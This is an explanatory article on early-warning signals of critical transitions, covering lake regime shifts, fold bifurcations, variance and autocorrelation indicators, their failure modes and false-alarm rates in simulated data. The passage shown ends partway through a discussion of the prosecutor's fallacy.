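# Early-warning signals of critical transitions and whether they could detect regime shifts caused by AI

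## What a critical transition is and what the warning signals measure

An early-warning signal of a critical transition is a statistic, computed from data on a system, that researchers expect to change before the system shifts abruptly into a different state. Since the 2000s, they have looked for such signals in ecosystems, the climate, financial markets and human societies, because a system's visible condition may change too little before a shift to give warning.

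The usual example of a critical transition is a shallow lake with clear water and plants covering the bottom. Each year a little more phosphorus washes in from farms and sewage, and for a long time the lake barely changes. Then the plants vanish, algae take over and the water turns murky. Even if the local authority cuts the phosphorus back to its level of a few years earlier, when the water was still clear, the lake stays murky.

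### A lake with two states

Phosphorus inflow is the driver, the outside condition whose change pushes the system. Feedback makes the lake's response so lopsided. Submerged plants hold the sediment down and suppress algae, which keeps the water clear and gives the plants light. In a murky lake, the shade stops plants from establishing, so they can't hold the algae back. *From Critical Transitions to Sustainability Transformations* (Krueger, Halder and colleagues, 2026) describes both loops. Each is a positive feedback, in which the state of the lake creates the conditions that preserve it.

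Scheffer and Carpenter (2003), in *Catastrophic regime shifts in ecosystems*, use a simple graphical model to show how a feedback like this produces two possible states. Their example is vegetation and rainfall in dry regions, but the same reasoning applies to lakes. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the water's murkiness is twice the phosphorus level without plants and equal to it with plants, and that plants die wherever murkiness exceeds 10. Below a phosphorus level of 5, even a bare lake is clear enough for plants, so they always come back. Above 10, even a lake full of plants is too murky for them. Between 5 and 10, the lake can be in either state. At a level of 7, for example, murkiness is 7 in a lake with plants, so they survive, but 14 in a lake without them, so they can't return.

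With the same numbers, restoring the old conditions does not restore the old lake. The clear lake keeps its plants until phosphorus reaches 10, then loses them, and murkiness doubles. The plants don't return when phosphorus is lowered to 9 or 7, only when it falls below 5. This gap between the points of collapse and recovery is called hysteresis. Scheffer and Carpenter show an example from Lake Veluwe in the Netherlands, where the area covered by stoneworts (a group of submerged plants) followed one path as phosphorus rose and a different one as it fell. They also stress that a positive feedback produces a second state only if it is strong enough.

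The other standard picture is a ball in a valley. The ball's position represents the state of the lake, each valley is a stable state, and the hilltop between two valleys is the border between them. Changing the driver reshapes the landscape. As phosphorus builds up, the clear-water valley shrinks while its bottom hardly moves, so the lake looks the same but smaller and smaller disturbances can push the ball over the hill. Eventually the valley bottom and the hilltop meet and vanish, and the ball rolls away without a push. Mathematicians call that meeting point a fold bifurcation, and it is the standard model of a tipping point.

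Caribbean coral reefs show how people can miss the slow causes of a sudden shift. Scheffer and Carpenter write that research teams had studied the reefs for decades, yet no researcher foresaw that most of the reefs would end up covered in algae. Nutrients from changed land use had favoured algae for years, but fish ate the algae, and when fishing thinned out the fish, a sea urchin ate it instead. Then a disease struck the urchins. The disease was the obvious cause, but the slow changes before it had left the reefs with nothing else to keep the algae in check.

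Interventions in real lakes partly fit the two-state picture. Flooded gravel pits in one area of the UK settled into a clear or a turbid state depending on how they were dug, and stayed that way for decades. Temporarily reducing the fish in one turbid pit turned it clear for the long term. But Lake Zwemlust in the Netherlands stayed clear for only six years after similar treatment before it started becoming turbid again, so what looked like a second stable state may have been a slow return to the first. Krueger and colleagues also cite work that found a linear relation between nutrients and algae over several years, with no sign of alternative states. Researchers still dispute how many lakes behave like the illustration.

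### Regime shift, critical transition, tipping point

Authors often use "regime shift", "critical transition" and "tipping point" interchangeably. A regime shift is a large, abrupt and lasting change in how a system works, whatever its mechanism. A critical transition is a regime shift that happens because a slowly changing condition has passed a point where the current state stops being stable. A tipping point is the threshold at which a small further change sends the system to a different state. In the made-up lake, the loss of the plants is the regime shift, the phosphorus level of 10 is the tipping point, and the shift counts as a critical transition because phosphorus rose slowly to that level. Ecologists use "critical" for a jump, whereas in physics, as Krueger and colleagues point out, a critical point marks a continuous change, such as a metal gradually becoming magnetic as it cools.

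To call a shift critical, a researcher needs a good deal more than a sudden jump in a graph. O’Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, list five criteria and set out which of them other kinds of shift also meet:

| Kind of shift | Abrupt change | Positive feedback | Gradual driver | Two or more distinct states in the data | Hysteresis |
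|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical transition | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Sudden step in the driver | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| Large random disturbance, driver unchanged | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Steep but continuous response to the driver | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |

Only hysteresis separates the first row from the last, and researchers can't check for it until the driver has gone back down. Many records stop before then. Even a record that includes the return can mislead because, as Scheffer and Carpenter warn, a loop also appears when the system merely lags behind a fast-moving driver. The system's speed matters only relative to the driver's. The collapse of vegetation in the Sahara some 5,000 to 6,000 years ago may have taken a century, but that was fast compared with the change in the Earth's orbit that drove it. Scheffer and Carpenter conclude that field data can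 hint at alternative states but never prove them, and O'Brien and colleagues also leave confirmation to experiments and models. This complicates tests of warning signals, because the theory predicts them most clearly for the first row and it is often unclear which row a historical shift belongs in.

### Four signals, and a fifth

Three of the five signals come from a slowing of recovery. A ball pushed a little way up the side of a steep valley rolls back quickly, but in a shallow valley it returns slowly. The recovery rate is the speed at which a small deviation dies away. It falls to zero at the tipping point, and the slowdown on the way there is called critical slowing down. According to the 2009 review *Early-warning signals for critical transitions*, by Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues, this slowdown usually starts far from the tipping point in models and proceeds smoothly, which is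 why researchers hope to use it as a warning.

Slower recovery is therefore the most direct signal. Someone could disturb the lake slightly and time its return, and the disturbance can be small enough not to endanger the lake. Repeated tests are impractical for most natural systems, but weather and other shocks disturb these systems all the time, so researchers try to infer the slowing from the resulting fluctuations.

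When a system recovers more slowly from shocks, its variance rises, because the effects of earlier shocks are still present when new ones arrive and they add up. Lag-1 autocorrelation, the correlation between each value in a series and the one before it, also rises. If a disturbance to the water's clarity fades within hours, Tuesday's deviation from the average is a poor guide to Wednesday's, but if it takes a month to fade, the two will be nearly equal. In a model of a harvested population, Scheffer and colleagues compared a low harvest rate with one close to the tipping point. The standard deviation of the population rose from 0.016 to 0.091, and the lag-1 autocorrelation from 0.76 to 0.90.

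Variance alone is a less reliable signal than autocorrelation. Dakos, Boulton and colleagues (2024), in *Tipping point detection and early warnings in climate, ecological, and human systems*, note that variance also changes when the outside forcing changes. A run of stormy years, for example, would make a lake more variable without bringing it closer to collapse. They note that researchers often report variance together with autocorrelation for this reason.

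Flickering occurs when strong disturbances push the system over the hill into the other valley and back, perhaps several times, before it shifts for good. A lake that turns murky for one summer and then clears may be flickering. This can happen without any slowing down, as long as a second state is within reach. The fifth signal, skewness, measures how lopsided the distribution of values is. Near a tipping point, the valley slopes more gently on the side facing the alternative state, so the system stays on that side longer. Skewness can go up or down, depending on whether the alternative state lies above or below the current one.

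### Computing a signal from a record

Dakos, Carpenter and colleagues (2012), in *Methods for Detecting Early Warnings of Critical Transitions in Time Series*, go through the procedure on simulated data, where they know for certain that a critical transition took place. Their model is a resource, such as pasture, under grazing. They raised the grazing rate steadily over 1,000 time steps, past the tipping point at a rate of about 2.604, and the resource collapsed at around step 970. The analysis then runs as follows:

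1. Keep only the part of the record before the collapse, here 970 values at equal intervals.
2. Remove the trend. They smoothed the series, with a smoothing width of 10% of its length, and subtracted the smooth curve to leave the fluctuations around it.
3. Take a window half as long as the record, 485 values, and compute the autocorrelation, standard deviation and skewness inside it. Slide the window forward and compute them again, up to the end.
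4. Score how consistently each statistic rises, using Kendall's tau.

Kendall's tau compares every pair of points in a series. It subtracts the number of pairs in which the later value is lower from the number in which it is higher, then divides the difference by the total number of pairs. A series that always rises scores 1, one that always falls scores −1, and one with no overall direction scores near 0. For the autocorrelations 0.50, 0.55, 0.53 and 0.60, five of the six pairs rise and one falls, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

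In the grazing model, autocorrelation rose almost linearly, with a tau of 0.944 after detrending and 0.911 without it. The standard deviation also rose, while skewness fell, as expected before a collapse, but irregularly (tau of −0.475). A second simulation, with stronger noise and 10,000 steps, produced flickering. Its standard deviation rose until about step 8,000 and then began to fall. An analyst who knew only that variance should rise before a transition would have misread that fall as a sign of lower risk. Dakos and colleagues add that methods for detecting flickering are not strictly early warnings, because the system has already changed state repeatedly by then.

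Choices at each step can create a false signal or hide a real one. A trend left in the data can look like an approaching transition. Smoothing that follows the data too closely removes the slow fluctuations the analyst is looking for. Filling in missing values can add spurious correlation, and measurements taken too far apart will miss the recovery.

Neighbouring windows share nearly all their values, so the statistic changes smoothly from one to the next and can produce a high tau by chance. Dakos and colleagues therefore compare the observed tau with those from 1,000 artificial records, generated by a simple statistical model fitted to the same fluctuations but with no transition built in. If many of the artificial records have a tau as high, the rise is weak evidence of an approaching transition. The first step also relies on hindsight, because someone watching a real lake does not know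 where the record will end.

### How the idea developed

Physicists studied slowing down near a threshold before ecologists did. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes (2026), in *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, trace the idea to Van Hove's work on magnets and to Landau and Khalatnikov. René Thom's catastrophe theory, a separate line of work, fell out of use after severe criticism of its methods, but it left the idea of "catastrophe flags", a phrase Kefi et al. (2013) credit to Gilmore in 1981. In 1984 Wissel brought slowing down into ecology by showing that a system's return time after a disturbance grows without limit as the system nears a threshold. Little came of this for two decades. In 2003 Scheffer and Carpenter still listed early warnings among the outstanding challenges and thought shifts were probably very difficult to foresee.

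In 2004, Held and Kleinen found rising autocorrelation in a model of the Atlantic overturning circulation. Carpenter and Brock found rising variance in a lake model in 2006, and in 2008 Dakos and colleagues reported rising autocorrelation before eight abrupt climate changes in the distant past. Scheffer and colleagues brought these results together in a 2009 review and argued that the same signals should appear in systems as different as lakes, brains and markets. For their 2024 review, Dakos and colleagues searched the literature and found 887 publications from 2004 to early 2023. The same search for 1960 to 2004 found 11, one of which concerned bifurcations.

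Most of the case studies in that review reported success, which is encouraging. But a case study usually starts from a system already known to have shifted, so it can show that the signal came first but not how often the same signal rises in systems that don't shift. False alarms seem likely, because slowing down also precedes some smooth and harmless changes, and autocorrelation and variance can rise by chance or because outside disturbances change. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes call the signals "necessary but not sufficient" for an approaching transition. Even "necessary" seems too strong, since they also describe models in which recovery speeds up before the shift, and shifts caused by a single large shock with no slowing beforehand. The evidence therefore needs to show whether a rising indicator can distinguish a system that is about to shift from one that is not.

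## Why fluctuations grow before some tipping points and not others

A short derivation shows how much variance and autocorrelation rise as a system's recovery slows, and which conditions this prediction depends on. If one of these conditions fails, the system can shift without a warning, or produce a warning and never shift.

### From the recovery rate to the signals

Let y be a system's deviation from equilibrium, such as how much murkier a lake is today than usual. Near equilibrium, y follows the equation

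dy = −αy dt + σ dW

The first term is the pull back towards equilibrium. In a short time dt, the deviation shrinks by a fraction α dt, so α is the recovery rate. The second term stands for weather and other random pushes. Their strength is σ, and dW is a new random number at every instant, with mean zero and variance dt. Physicists call this white noise because each push is independent of the ones before it.

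The variance V settles where the pull and the pushes balance. In time dt, the pull multiplies every deviation by 1 − α dt, which lowers the variance by about 2αV dt. The pushes add σ² dt. The gain equals the loss when 2αV = σ², so

V = σ²/2α

Halving the recovery rate therefore doubles the variance.

The autocorrelation compares two measurements separated by a time Δ. By the second measurement, the first deviation has decayed to a fraction exp(−αΔ) of its size. New pushes arrive in between, but they are as likely to go up as down, so they don't change the average. The correlation between the two measurements is therefore exp(−αΔ). It doesn't depend on σ, so stronger pushes raise the variance but don't change the autocorrelation. An analyst can also use the formula to estimate α from a measured autocorrelation.

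The last step links α to the driver. The simplest equation with a fold bifurcation is dx/dt = −(x² + p), where p is the scaled distance of the driver from the threshold, negative before it and zero at it. Before the threshold, the system has a stable equilibrium at √|p|, the bottom of the valley, and an unstable one at −√|p|, the top of the hill. A small deviation y from the valley bottom changes dx/dt by −2√|p| × y, plus a negligible y² term, so α = 2√|p|. Any ordinary fold reduces to this equation close to its threshold, so researchers expect the same signals in very different systems.

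With σ = 0.1 and Δ = 1, the formulas give:

| Driver p | Recovery rate α | Variance | Autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | 0.0025 | 0.14 |
| −0.25 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.37 |
| −0.01 | 0.2 | 0.025 | 0.82 |

Much of the rise comes late. At p = −0.5, halfway from −1 to the threshold, the variance is up by 41% and the autocorrelation is still only 0.24. At p = −0.25, three quarters of the way, the variance has only doubled. It then grows fivefold over the next 24% of the distance.

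The system may tip before it reaches the last row. At p = −0.01, the valley bottom and the hilltop are only 0.2 apart, and a typical fluctuation (the square root of the variance) is 0.16. Ritchie and Sieber (2015), in *Early-warning indicators for rate-induced tipping*, use a formula by the physicist Hendrik Kramers for the average time until noise carries a system over the hill. This time grows exponentially with the height of the hill relative to the noise. In the worked example, it is about 46,000 time units at p = −0.1, under 300 at p = −0.05 and, very roughly, 40 at p = −0.01. Unless the driver moves quickly through the last stretch, the system will probably tip before the autocorrelation reaches 0.82. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2026), in *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify*, call this a "race against the clock", because analysts must collect enough data before noise tips the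 system.

### Four assumptions

Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues (2026), in *From trends to optimized forecasts*, list the assumptions that this kind of estimate needs:

1. The system passes slowly through a bifurcation, at which a stable equilibrium loses its stability.
2. The noise is simple, typically white, and weak enough for the linear equation to hold.
3. The data are good enough, long enough and frequent enough to estimate the recovery rate.
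4. The system is close enough to the threshold for the simple equation to apply, and the driver changes slowly and with a consistent trend.

They add that researchers don't always state these assumptions, and that it is often unclear how to check them in a given system.

### Shifts caused by noise and shocks

In noise-induced tipping, the first assumption fails because the system can tip while the driver stays constant. If p is held at −0.1 in the worked example, the recovery rate stays at 0.63 and the autocorrelation at 0.53 until the system tips, so there is no trend to find. Doubling the noise level σ from 0.1 to 0.2 cuts the average wait before tipping from about 46,000 time units to about 80.

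Noise and a changing driver often cause a shift together, because smaller disturbances can tip the system as the driver nears the threshold. Early-warning signals can therefore rise before a shift that noise triggers. In that case, they show that the system is becoming more vulnerable, but not when it will shift.

Flickering comes from the same process in a system with two valleys. Ashwin, Bastiaansen and colleagues (2025), in *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades*, use a standard model of this kind, dx/dt = 3x − x³ + λ, where λ is the driver. The system starts in the lower valley, which disappears at λ = 2. Adding strong noise (σ = 1) and applying Kramers' formula gives these average waits:

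| Driver λ | Wait before leaving the original valley | Wait before returning to it |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 6,600 | 9 |
| 0 | 130 | 130 |
| 1 | 9 | 6,600 |

At first, visits to the other valley are rare and short. They become more frequent and longer until the system divides its time equally between the two valleys, and by λ = 1 it has effectively moved for good, although the original valley still exists. Halving the noise raises the wait at λ = 0 from 130 time units to about 100 million, so the system no longer flickers on any practical timescale. Flickering therefore needs strong noise as well as a second state. *Network resilience* (2020) gives the usual explanation for flickering before a shift, which is that the border between the states gets lower. The waits in the table qualify this, because returning gets harder as leaving gets easier.

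When a system flickers, the variance also reflects the distance between the two valleys. At λ = 0, the variance is about 0.08 within one valley but about 3 in a record that includes both, so nearly all of it comes from that distance. The variance falls again once the system spends most of its time in the new state, which may explain the late fall in standard deviation in the flickering simulation by Dakos and colleagues.

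A single large shock can tip a system that has not weakened first. In the first worked example at p = −1, the hilltop is 2 units from the valley bottom, so any sudden push of more than 2 in that direction tips the system, however fast it normally recovers. Smaller shocks can add up if they come close together. Two pushes of 1.2 tip the system if they are less than about 0.4 time units apart, but not if they are a full unit apart. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (Hastings, Petrovskii and colleagues, 2026) lists shocks as a separate kind of tipping. It also distinguishes noise with "fat tails", in which very large pushes are rare but not negligible. Under such noise, the assumption of small fluctuations fails even if fluctuations are small most of the time.

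It can be hard to tell whether a shift happened because of an outside shock or because the system had already weakened. Boettiger, Ross and Hastings (2013), in *Early warning signals*, cite a suggestion that ecosystems were already under severe stress from climate change when the Chicxulub asteroid struck and mass extinction followed. They also describe lakes where floods regularly switch an invasive water fern between high and low abundance. A lake's recovery from small disturbances need not slow before such a switch, because the flood comes from outside the lake.

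### Shifts caused by a driver that moves too fast

In rate-induced tipping, the valley keeps its shape but moves, and the ball falls behind. One proposed example is the "compost bomb", in which peat soil has a stable state at every fixed temperature but releases a burst of carbon if it warms faster than a critical rate. Because the valley never becomes shallower, Ashwin and others saw no reason in earlier work to expect variance or autocorrelation to rise.

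Ritchie and Sieber show that fluctuations can grow before tipping caused by the speed of a driver's change. In their fold equation, the valley bottom and the hilltop move together, staying exactly 2 units apart. The ground is less curved towards the hilltop, so a ball that trails behind the valley bottom recovers more slowly. If the valley moved at a constant speed v, the ball would settle where its recovery rate is α = 2√(1 − v). That rate would be 2 when the valley is still, 1 at v = 0.75 and zero at v = 1. The formula is the same as for an ordinary fold, except that the driver's speed replaces its level.

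They then moved the valley along a smooth ramp, slightly too slowly to tip the system without noise. With weak noise, about 36% of runs tipped, most often about 1.5 time units after the valley was moving fastest. The autocorrelation had only just begun to rise at the moment of greatest speed, and the variance rose later still, but both rose before tipping. *Dynamical Stability Indicator based on Autoregressive Moving-Average Models* (2022) reports a similar rise before rate-induced tipping in a simple model of the Atlantic overturning circulation, although the date of tipping was partly a guess.

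These results make a practical warning unlikely. Ritchie and Sieber computed the indicators from the probability distribution over all possible runs, but someone watching a real system sees only one. Estimating a variance from one run takes a window of many recovery times, and the 1.5 time units of warning are only three recovery times long.

A system can also avoid tipping if the driver crosses the threshold but returns quickly enough, which researchers call a safe overshoot. In the first example, the valley is gone at p = 0.01, just past the threshold, but the slope is so gentle that the state takes about 16 time units to drift from 0.1 to −0.1. If the driver returns before the state drifts too far, the old valley reappears around the system. The signals before a safe overshoot can look the same as those before a collapse. Du Plessis and colleagues therefore argue that forecasts under fast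 change need information about the driver's future, as well as the system's current state and trend.

### Noise with a memory

White noise has no memory, but real disturbances often do. A warm week tends to follow a warm week, and a lake feels both. Physicists call noise of this kind red. Morr and Boers (2023), in *Detection of Approaching Critical Transitions in Natural Systems Driven by Red Noise*, model it as a disturbance that fades at its own rate, θ, while the system recovers at its rate α. They derive the variance and autocorrelation of the result, where κ is the strength of the disturbance:

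V = κ²/(2αθ(α + θ))

Autocorrelation = (α exp(−θΔ) − θ exp(−αΔ))/(α − θ)

Swapping α and θ leaves the formulas for variance and autocorrelation unchanged. Suppose both rates start at 1, with Δ = 1. If the system's recovery rate α falls to 0.2, the autocorrelation rises from 0.74 to 0.93 and the variance grows about eightfold. If instead the weather becomes more persistent and θ falls to 0.2, both indicators rise by exactly the same amounts, although the system is as stable as before. The usual check for a joint rise in variance and autocorrelation therefore can't distinguish the two cases.

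A real loss of stability can also go undetected if the disturbances become less autocorrelated while the system's recovery slows, because the effects of the two changes can cancel out.

Morr and Boers propose estimating the two rates together by fitting the formula to the autocorrelation at several intervals instead of one. This gives a fast rate and a slow one, but the fit alone can't determine which belongs to the system. They assume that the disturbances fade faster than the system recovers, which is common in climate science but needs outside knowledge to justify. In tests on simulated data, their method performed significantly better than existing ones.

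Red noise also makes the estimates less precise. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen find that the variance rises faster under red noise than under white noise, but that neighbouring values are so alike that analysts need longer windows to measure the variance. A smaller rise under white noise may therefore be easier to detect.

### Too few measurements, or the wrong ones

Even with ideal noise, a short record gives only a rough estimate of autocorrelation. In *Early warning signals for critical transitions in complex systems*, George, Kachhara and Ambika (2021) collect formulas that give a standard error of about 0.10 for an autocorrelation of 0.14 estimated from 100 points, and they regard such standard errors as a lower bound. In the worked example, the true autocorrelation has risen by only about 0.11 by the time the driver is halfway to the threshold, so the change would be barely detectable with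 100 points per window.

More data on the wrong variable won't help much. Most systems have many variables, and only some combination of them loses stability at the threshold. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen analyse a measurement that mixes this combination with fluctuations unrelated to the threshold. The variance of the mixture is the sum of a growing part and a constant part, and far from the threshold the constant part can be large enough to hide the growth.

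Suppose the worked example also includes a stable variable with a constant variance of 0.025, and a sensor can record only the sum of the two variables. The total variance is then 0.0275 at p = −1 and 0.030 at p = −0.25. Three quarters of the way to the tipping point, the critical variable's variance has doubled, but the variance of the sum has risen by only 9%. The critical variable's variance would be up 50%, the level that Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen use for illustration, at p = −0.44. The variance of the sum doesn't rise that much until about p = −0.024, where noise is likely to tip the system within some tens of time units.

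The error is worse for anyone trying to judge how much time is left. An analyst who mistook the sum for the critical variable and applied the fold formula at p = −0.25 would conclude that 84% of the original distance remained, when the true figure is 25%. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen prove that, in their model, this mistake always overestimates the remaining distance. They also show that the signal eventually appears, though late, unless the measurement misses the critical combination completely.

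Some variables never give a signal. In a version of the fold with inertia, Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen find that the variance of the system's position grows without limit near the threshold, while the variance of its velocity stays constant. Boettiger and colleagues describe a model by Boerlijst and others with juvenile fish, adult fish and their predators. Signals appeared only in the number of juveniles, and only when random disturbances hit the juveniles. No signal appeared when the same disturbances hit all three groups. *Tipping Point Forecasting in Non-Stationary Dynamics on Function Spaces* (2023) tests the standard indicators on a five-variable model of cloud cover that passes a tipping point. Autocorrelation didn't trend upwards in any variable, and variance did so only in the fraction of sky under cloud.

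Hastings and colleagues recommend variables that differ clearly between the system's normal state and the border with the alternative state. This is sensible, but it requires knowing roughly what the border looks like, which often means having a model or having seen an earlier collapse.

Systems with several variables can also produce false alarms. Take two variables that each recover at a rate of 1 under white noise of the same strength, and let the second push the first with strength k. Because the influence runs only one way, increasing k brings neither variable closer to losing its stability. But disturbances to the second variable pass into the first and build up there before they fade. As k increases from 0 to 5, the variance of the first variable grows more than thirteenfold and its autocorrelation rises from 0.37 to 0.71. *Ruelle--Pollicott Theory for Metastable Systems* (2026) cites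 work on a class of systems like this one, in which variance and autocorrelation rise far from any bifurcation.

### Trends that don't continue

Forecasting a tipping point from a rising indicator requires extrapolating the trend. For a fold, the natural quantity to extrapolate is α², which equals 4|p| and therefore falls linearly when the driver changes at a constant rate. In the worked example, it falls from 4 to 1 to 0.04. Ashwin and colleagues estimate α from the autocorrelation, fit a straight line to recent values of α² and find where the line reaches zero. They then construct cases in which the forecast fails even though every estimate is reasonable.

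The driver may reverse before it reaches the threshold. Ashwin and colleagues simulated a system with a threshold at 2 and a driver that rose from 0 to a peak of either 1.5 or 2.5 before falling again. Recovery slowed as the driver rose in both cases, but only the higher peak crossed the threshold. The forecasts were much less reliable than for a driver that moves in one direction, even with the best alarm level.

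In another of their examples, the variable that recovers most slowly at first has no role in the tipping. An analyst who tracks the slowest recovery sees almost no trend until near the end of the record, when the critical variable becomes the slowest and the decline in its recovery rate becomes visible. They also describe a system with two folds in sequence, in which the signals before the first collapse contain no usable information about the second.

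The way recovery slows also depends on the type of bifurcation. Du Plessis and colleagues note that the recovery rate α falls linearly as a system approaches a Hopf bifurcation, where a steady state gives way to oscillations, whereas α² falls linearly before a fold. Suppose the recovery rate has halved over 30 years while the driver changed at a constant rate. The system would be three quarters of the way to a fold, with 10 years left, but only halfway to a Hopf bifurcation, with 30 years left. Autocorrelation alone may not show which type lies ahead.

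A driver that speeds up shortens the warning further. Ashwin and colleagues study a slow system whose state drives a faster one. For a long time the slow system hardly changes, and neither does the pressure on the fast one. When the slow system tips, that pressure can rise past the fast system's threshold before the slow system has finished shifting. Warnings for the fast system then exist only while the slow one is tipping, even if the original cause had been building up for far longer. Watching only the slow system won't always work, because a driven system can tip when its driver does not, as Hastings and colleagues point out.

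### Slowing down without a collapse, and collapse without slowing down

Recovery can slow even where there is no threshold. Suppose a small change in the driver pushes the state with a force c. The state moves until the restoring force, which is the recovery rate α times the distance moved, equals c. That distance is c/α, so the same push moves the state further when α is smaller. Where a system responds steeply to its driver, it therefore also recovers slowly, whether or not the response includes a jump.

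At a fold, α reaches zero and the response becomes infinitely steep, whereas in a smooth transition α falls to a minimum and rises again. If α fell from 2 to 0.5, the worked example's variance would increase from 0.0025 to 0.01 and its autocorrelation from 0.14 to 0.61, and both would fall again as α rose. Boettiger and colleagues describe such a case in a model by Kéfi and others. As grazing increases, the population declines smoothly and could recover along the same path, but its standard deviation and autocorrelation still rise to a peak in the middle of the decline. Someone who has seen only the rise can't tell whether an abrupt or a gradual change will follow.

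Other harmless or gradual changes also have a point where α reaches zero. At a supercritical Hopf bifurcation, small oscillations start and grow gradually, and they disappear if the driver returns to its earlier level. At a transcritical bifurcation, a population shrinks smoothly to zero as conditions worsen, so an observer could predict the extinction from the falling population count alone.

Sudden collapses without slowing down are the more serious gap. Chaotic systems, which fluctuate irregularly even without noise, can collapse in a "crisis", when the range of their fluctuations touches the border of another state. Boettiger and colleagues describe a model by Schreiber in which a prey population collapses once predation passes a threshold. Before the collapse, the population's autocorrelation rises but its variance falls. In a food-chain model by Hastings and Wysham, the top predator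 dies out with no prior change in the variance or skewness of any species.

*Early warning signals of complex critical transitions in deterministic dynamics* (Evers, Borsboom and colleagues, 2024) sorts seven kinds of bifurcation by how dangerous they are and whether slowing down should precede them. Slowing down should precede all three safe kinds. Of the two dangerous kinds, it should precede the fold but not the crisis that destroys a chaotic state. Slowing down is therefore evidence about local stability but a poor guide to the size of the coming change. In the paper's simulations of four competing species without noise, however, various indicators worked well before most of the transitions, because the size and shape of the fluctuations changed as the driver changed. No single pattern held for all the transitions, so an analyst would need to know which transition to expect before knowing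 which change to look for.

| Kind of change | Does a signal come first? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Fold, slow driver, weak noise | Yes: variance and autocorrelation rise | Much of the rise comes late |
| Two states, strong noise | Often flickering | The lasting shift can come well before the fold |
| Noise-induced tipping, driver unchanged | No trend | Timing is a matter of chance |
| Single large shock | No | The cause comes from outside |
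| Rate-induced tipping | Sometimes, briefly | Too little time to measure it |
| Crisis in a chaotic system | No slowing down; other statistics may change | The direction of change depends on the system |
| Driver turns back, or safe overshoot | Yes | No shift follows |
| Gentle Hopf or transcritical bifurcation | Yes | The change is gradual |
| Steep but smooth response | Yes, up to a peak | No threshold exists |
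| More persistent disturbances, stability unchanged | Yes | The signal is false |

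## False alarm rates in simulated data and what an error costs

In theory, warning signals can rise when no shift follows, or fail to rise before one. To measure how often each error happens, researchers need many systems whose outcomes they know. The historical record contains few of these, so researchers use simulations. They choose whether the simulated driver moves towards a threshold, so they can mark every alarm as right or wrong.

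### Scoring a warning signal

Imagine records from nine simulated lakes. The driver pushed four of them past a tipping point and left the other five alone. An analyst who doesn't know which are which computes the autocorrelation in a sliding window and scores its trend with Kendall's tau:

| Lakes | Tau of the autocorrelation |
|---|---|
| Four that tipped | 0.9, 0.7, 0.6, 0.2 |
| Five that stayed stable | 0.8, 0.4, 0.1, −0.3, −0.5 |

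If the analyst raises an alarm whenever tau exceeds 0.5, three of the four tipping lakes trigger it, a true positive rate of 75%. One of the five stable lakes also triggers it, a false positive rate of 20%. A stricter threshold of 0.85 avoids the false alarm but detects only one tipping lake. A threshold of 0.15 detects all four but raises the false positive rate to 40%.

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots an indicator's true positive rate against its false positive rate at every possible threshold. If the indicator is no better than chance, stable systems set off the alarm as often as tipping ones, so the curve follows the diagonal and the area under it (the AUC) is 0.5. A perfect indicator has an AUC of 1, because its curve passes through the point where the true positive rate is 100% and the false positive rate is zero. The AUC also equals the share of pairs of one tipping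 and one stable lake in which the tipping lake has the higher score. The tipping lake scores higher in 16 of the 20 pairs here, so the AUC is 0.80.

A user still has to pick one threshold. Du Plessis and colleagues call the point nearest the perfect corner the optimal choice, here a threshold of 0.5. They also describe informedness, the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, which is higher at a threshold of 0.15 (0.60) than at 0.5 (0.55). Neither rule accounts for how much worse a missed collapse is than a false alarm.

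### How well variance separates the two cases

Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, estimated error rates for three records. The first had 40 measurements of a simulated population that worsening conditions pushed through a fold. The second had 16 measurements of a laboratory population of water fleas that experimenters were driving towards collapse. The third had 121 points from an Antarctic ice-core record of a past glaciation.

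A single record can't provide an error rate, so one study fitted two equations to each record. In the first, the system stays equally stable throughout, while in the second, the driver moves steadily towards a fold. The study simulated 500 new records from each fitted equation, computed the usual indicators and measured their trends with Kendall's tau. The tau values for stable and deteriorating systems overlapped heavily. In a separate simulation of a stable population, autocorrelation rose with a tau of 0.7 by chance.

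They also tested a more demanding method, which fits both equations to a record and raises an alarm if the deteriorating one makes the data sufficiently more probable. The results for variance and for this likelihood method were:

| Record | Collapses caught at a 5% false positive rate: variance | Same: likelihood | False positive rate needed to catch 90%: variance | Same: likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
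| Simulated population | 25% | 61% | 49% | 55% |
| Water fleas | 5.0% | 34% | 81% | 35% |
| Ice core | 5.4% | 100% | 93% | 0% |

A strict variance alarm was almost worthless for the water fleas and the ice core, since tipping systems set it off about as often as stable ones did. Boettiger and Hastings call their analysis a "best-case scenario" because the simulated systems satisfied the assumptions behind the indicators. The likelihood method had a further advantage, since the data it classified came from the same equations that it fits. Its perfect score on the ice core shows that 121 data points are enough to tell those two equations apart, but the real climate may follow neither.

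Variance can also fail as a warning signal when the strength of the random pushes depends on the state of the system, as it often does in biology, according to Proverbio, Skupin and Gonçalves (2023) in *Systematic analysis and optimization of early warning signals for critical transitions*. This dependence affects variance but not autocorrelation. If the pushes are proportional to the size of a population, the variance is proportional to the size squared divided by the recovery rate. When both the population and its recovery rate halve, the variance halves instead of doubling, and an analyst waiting for it to rise will miss the collapse.

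### Records chosen because they ended in a collapse

Researchers who test indicators on historical shifts face a different problem, which resembles the prosecutor's fallacy, the mistake of confusing the chance that an innocent person would match the evidence with the chance that a person who matches is innocent. *The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony* (2025) gives the example of a purse thief with red hair and brown eyes in a city of two million, where 200 people fit the description. An innocent resident has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of matching, but if the match is the only evidence against a man, the chance that he is guilty is 1 in 200.

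Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, apply this fallacy to sudden shifts. A stable system very rarely collapses by chance, but someone who searches a long history for collapses will pick out those rare cases along with the systems that a driver pushed over a threshold.

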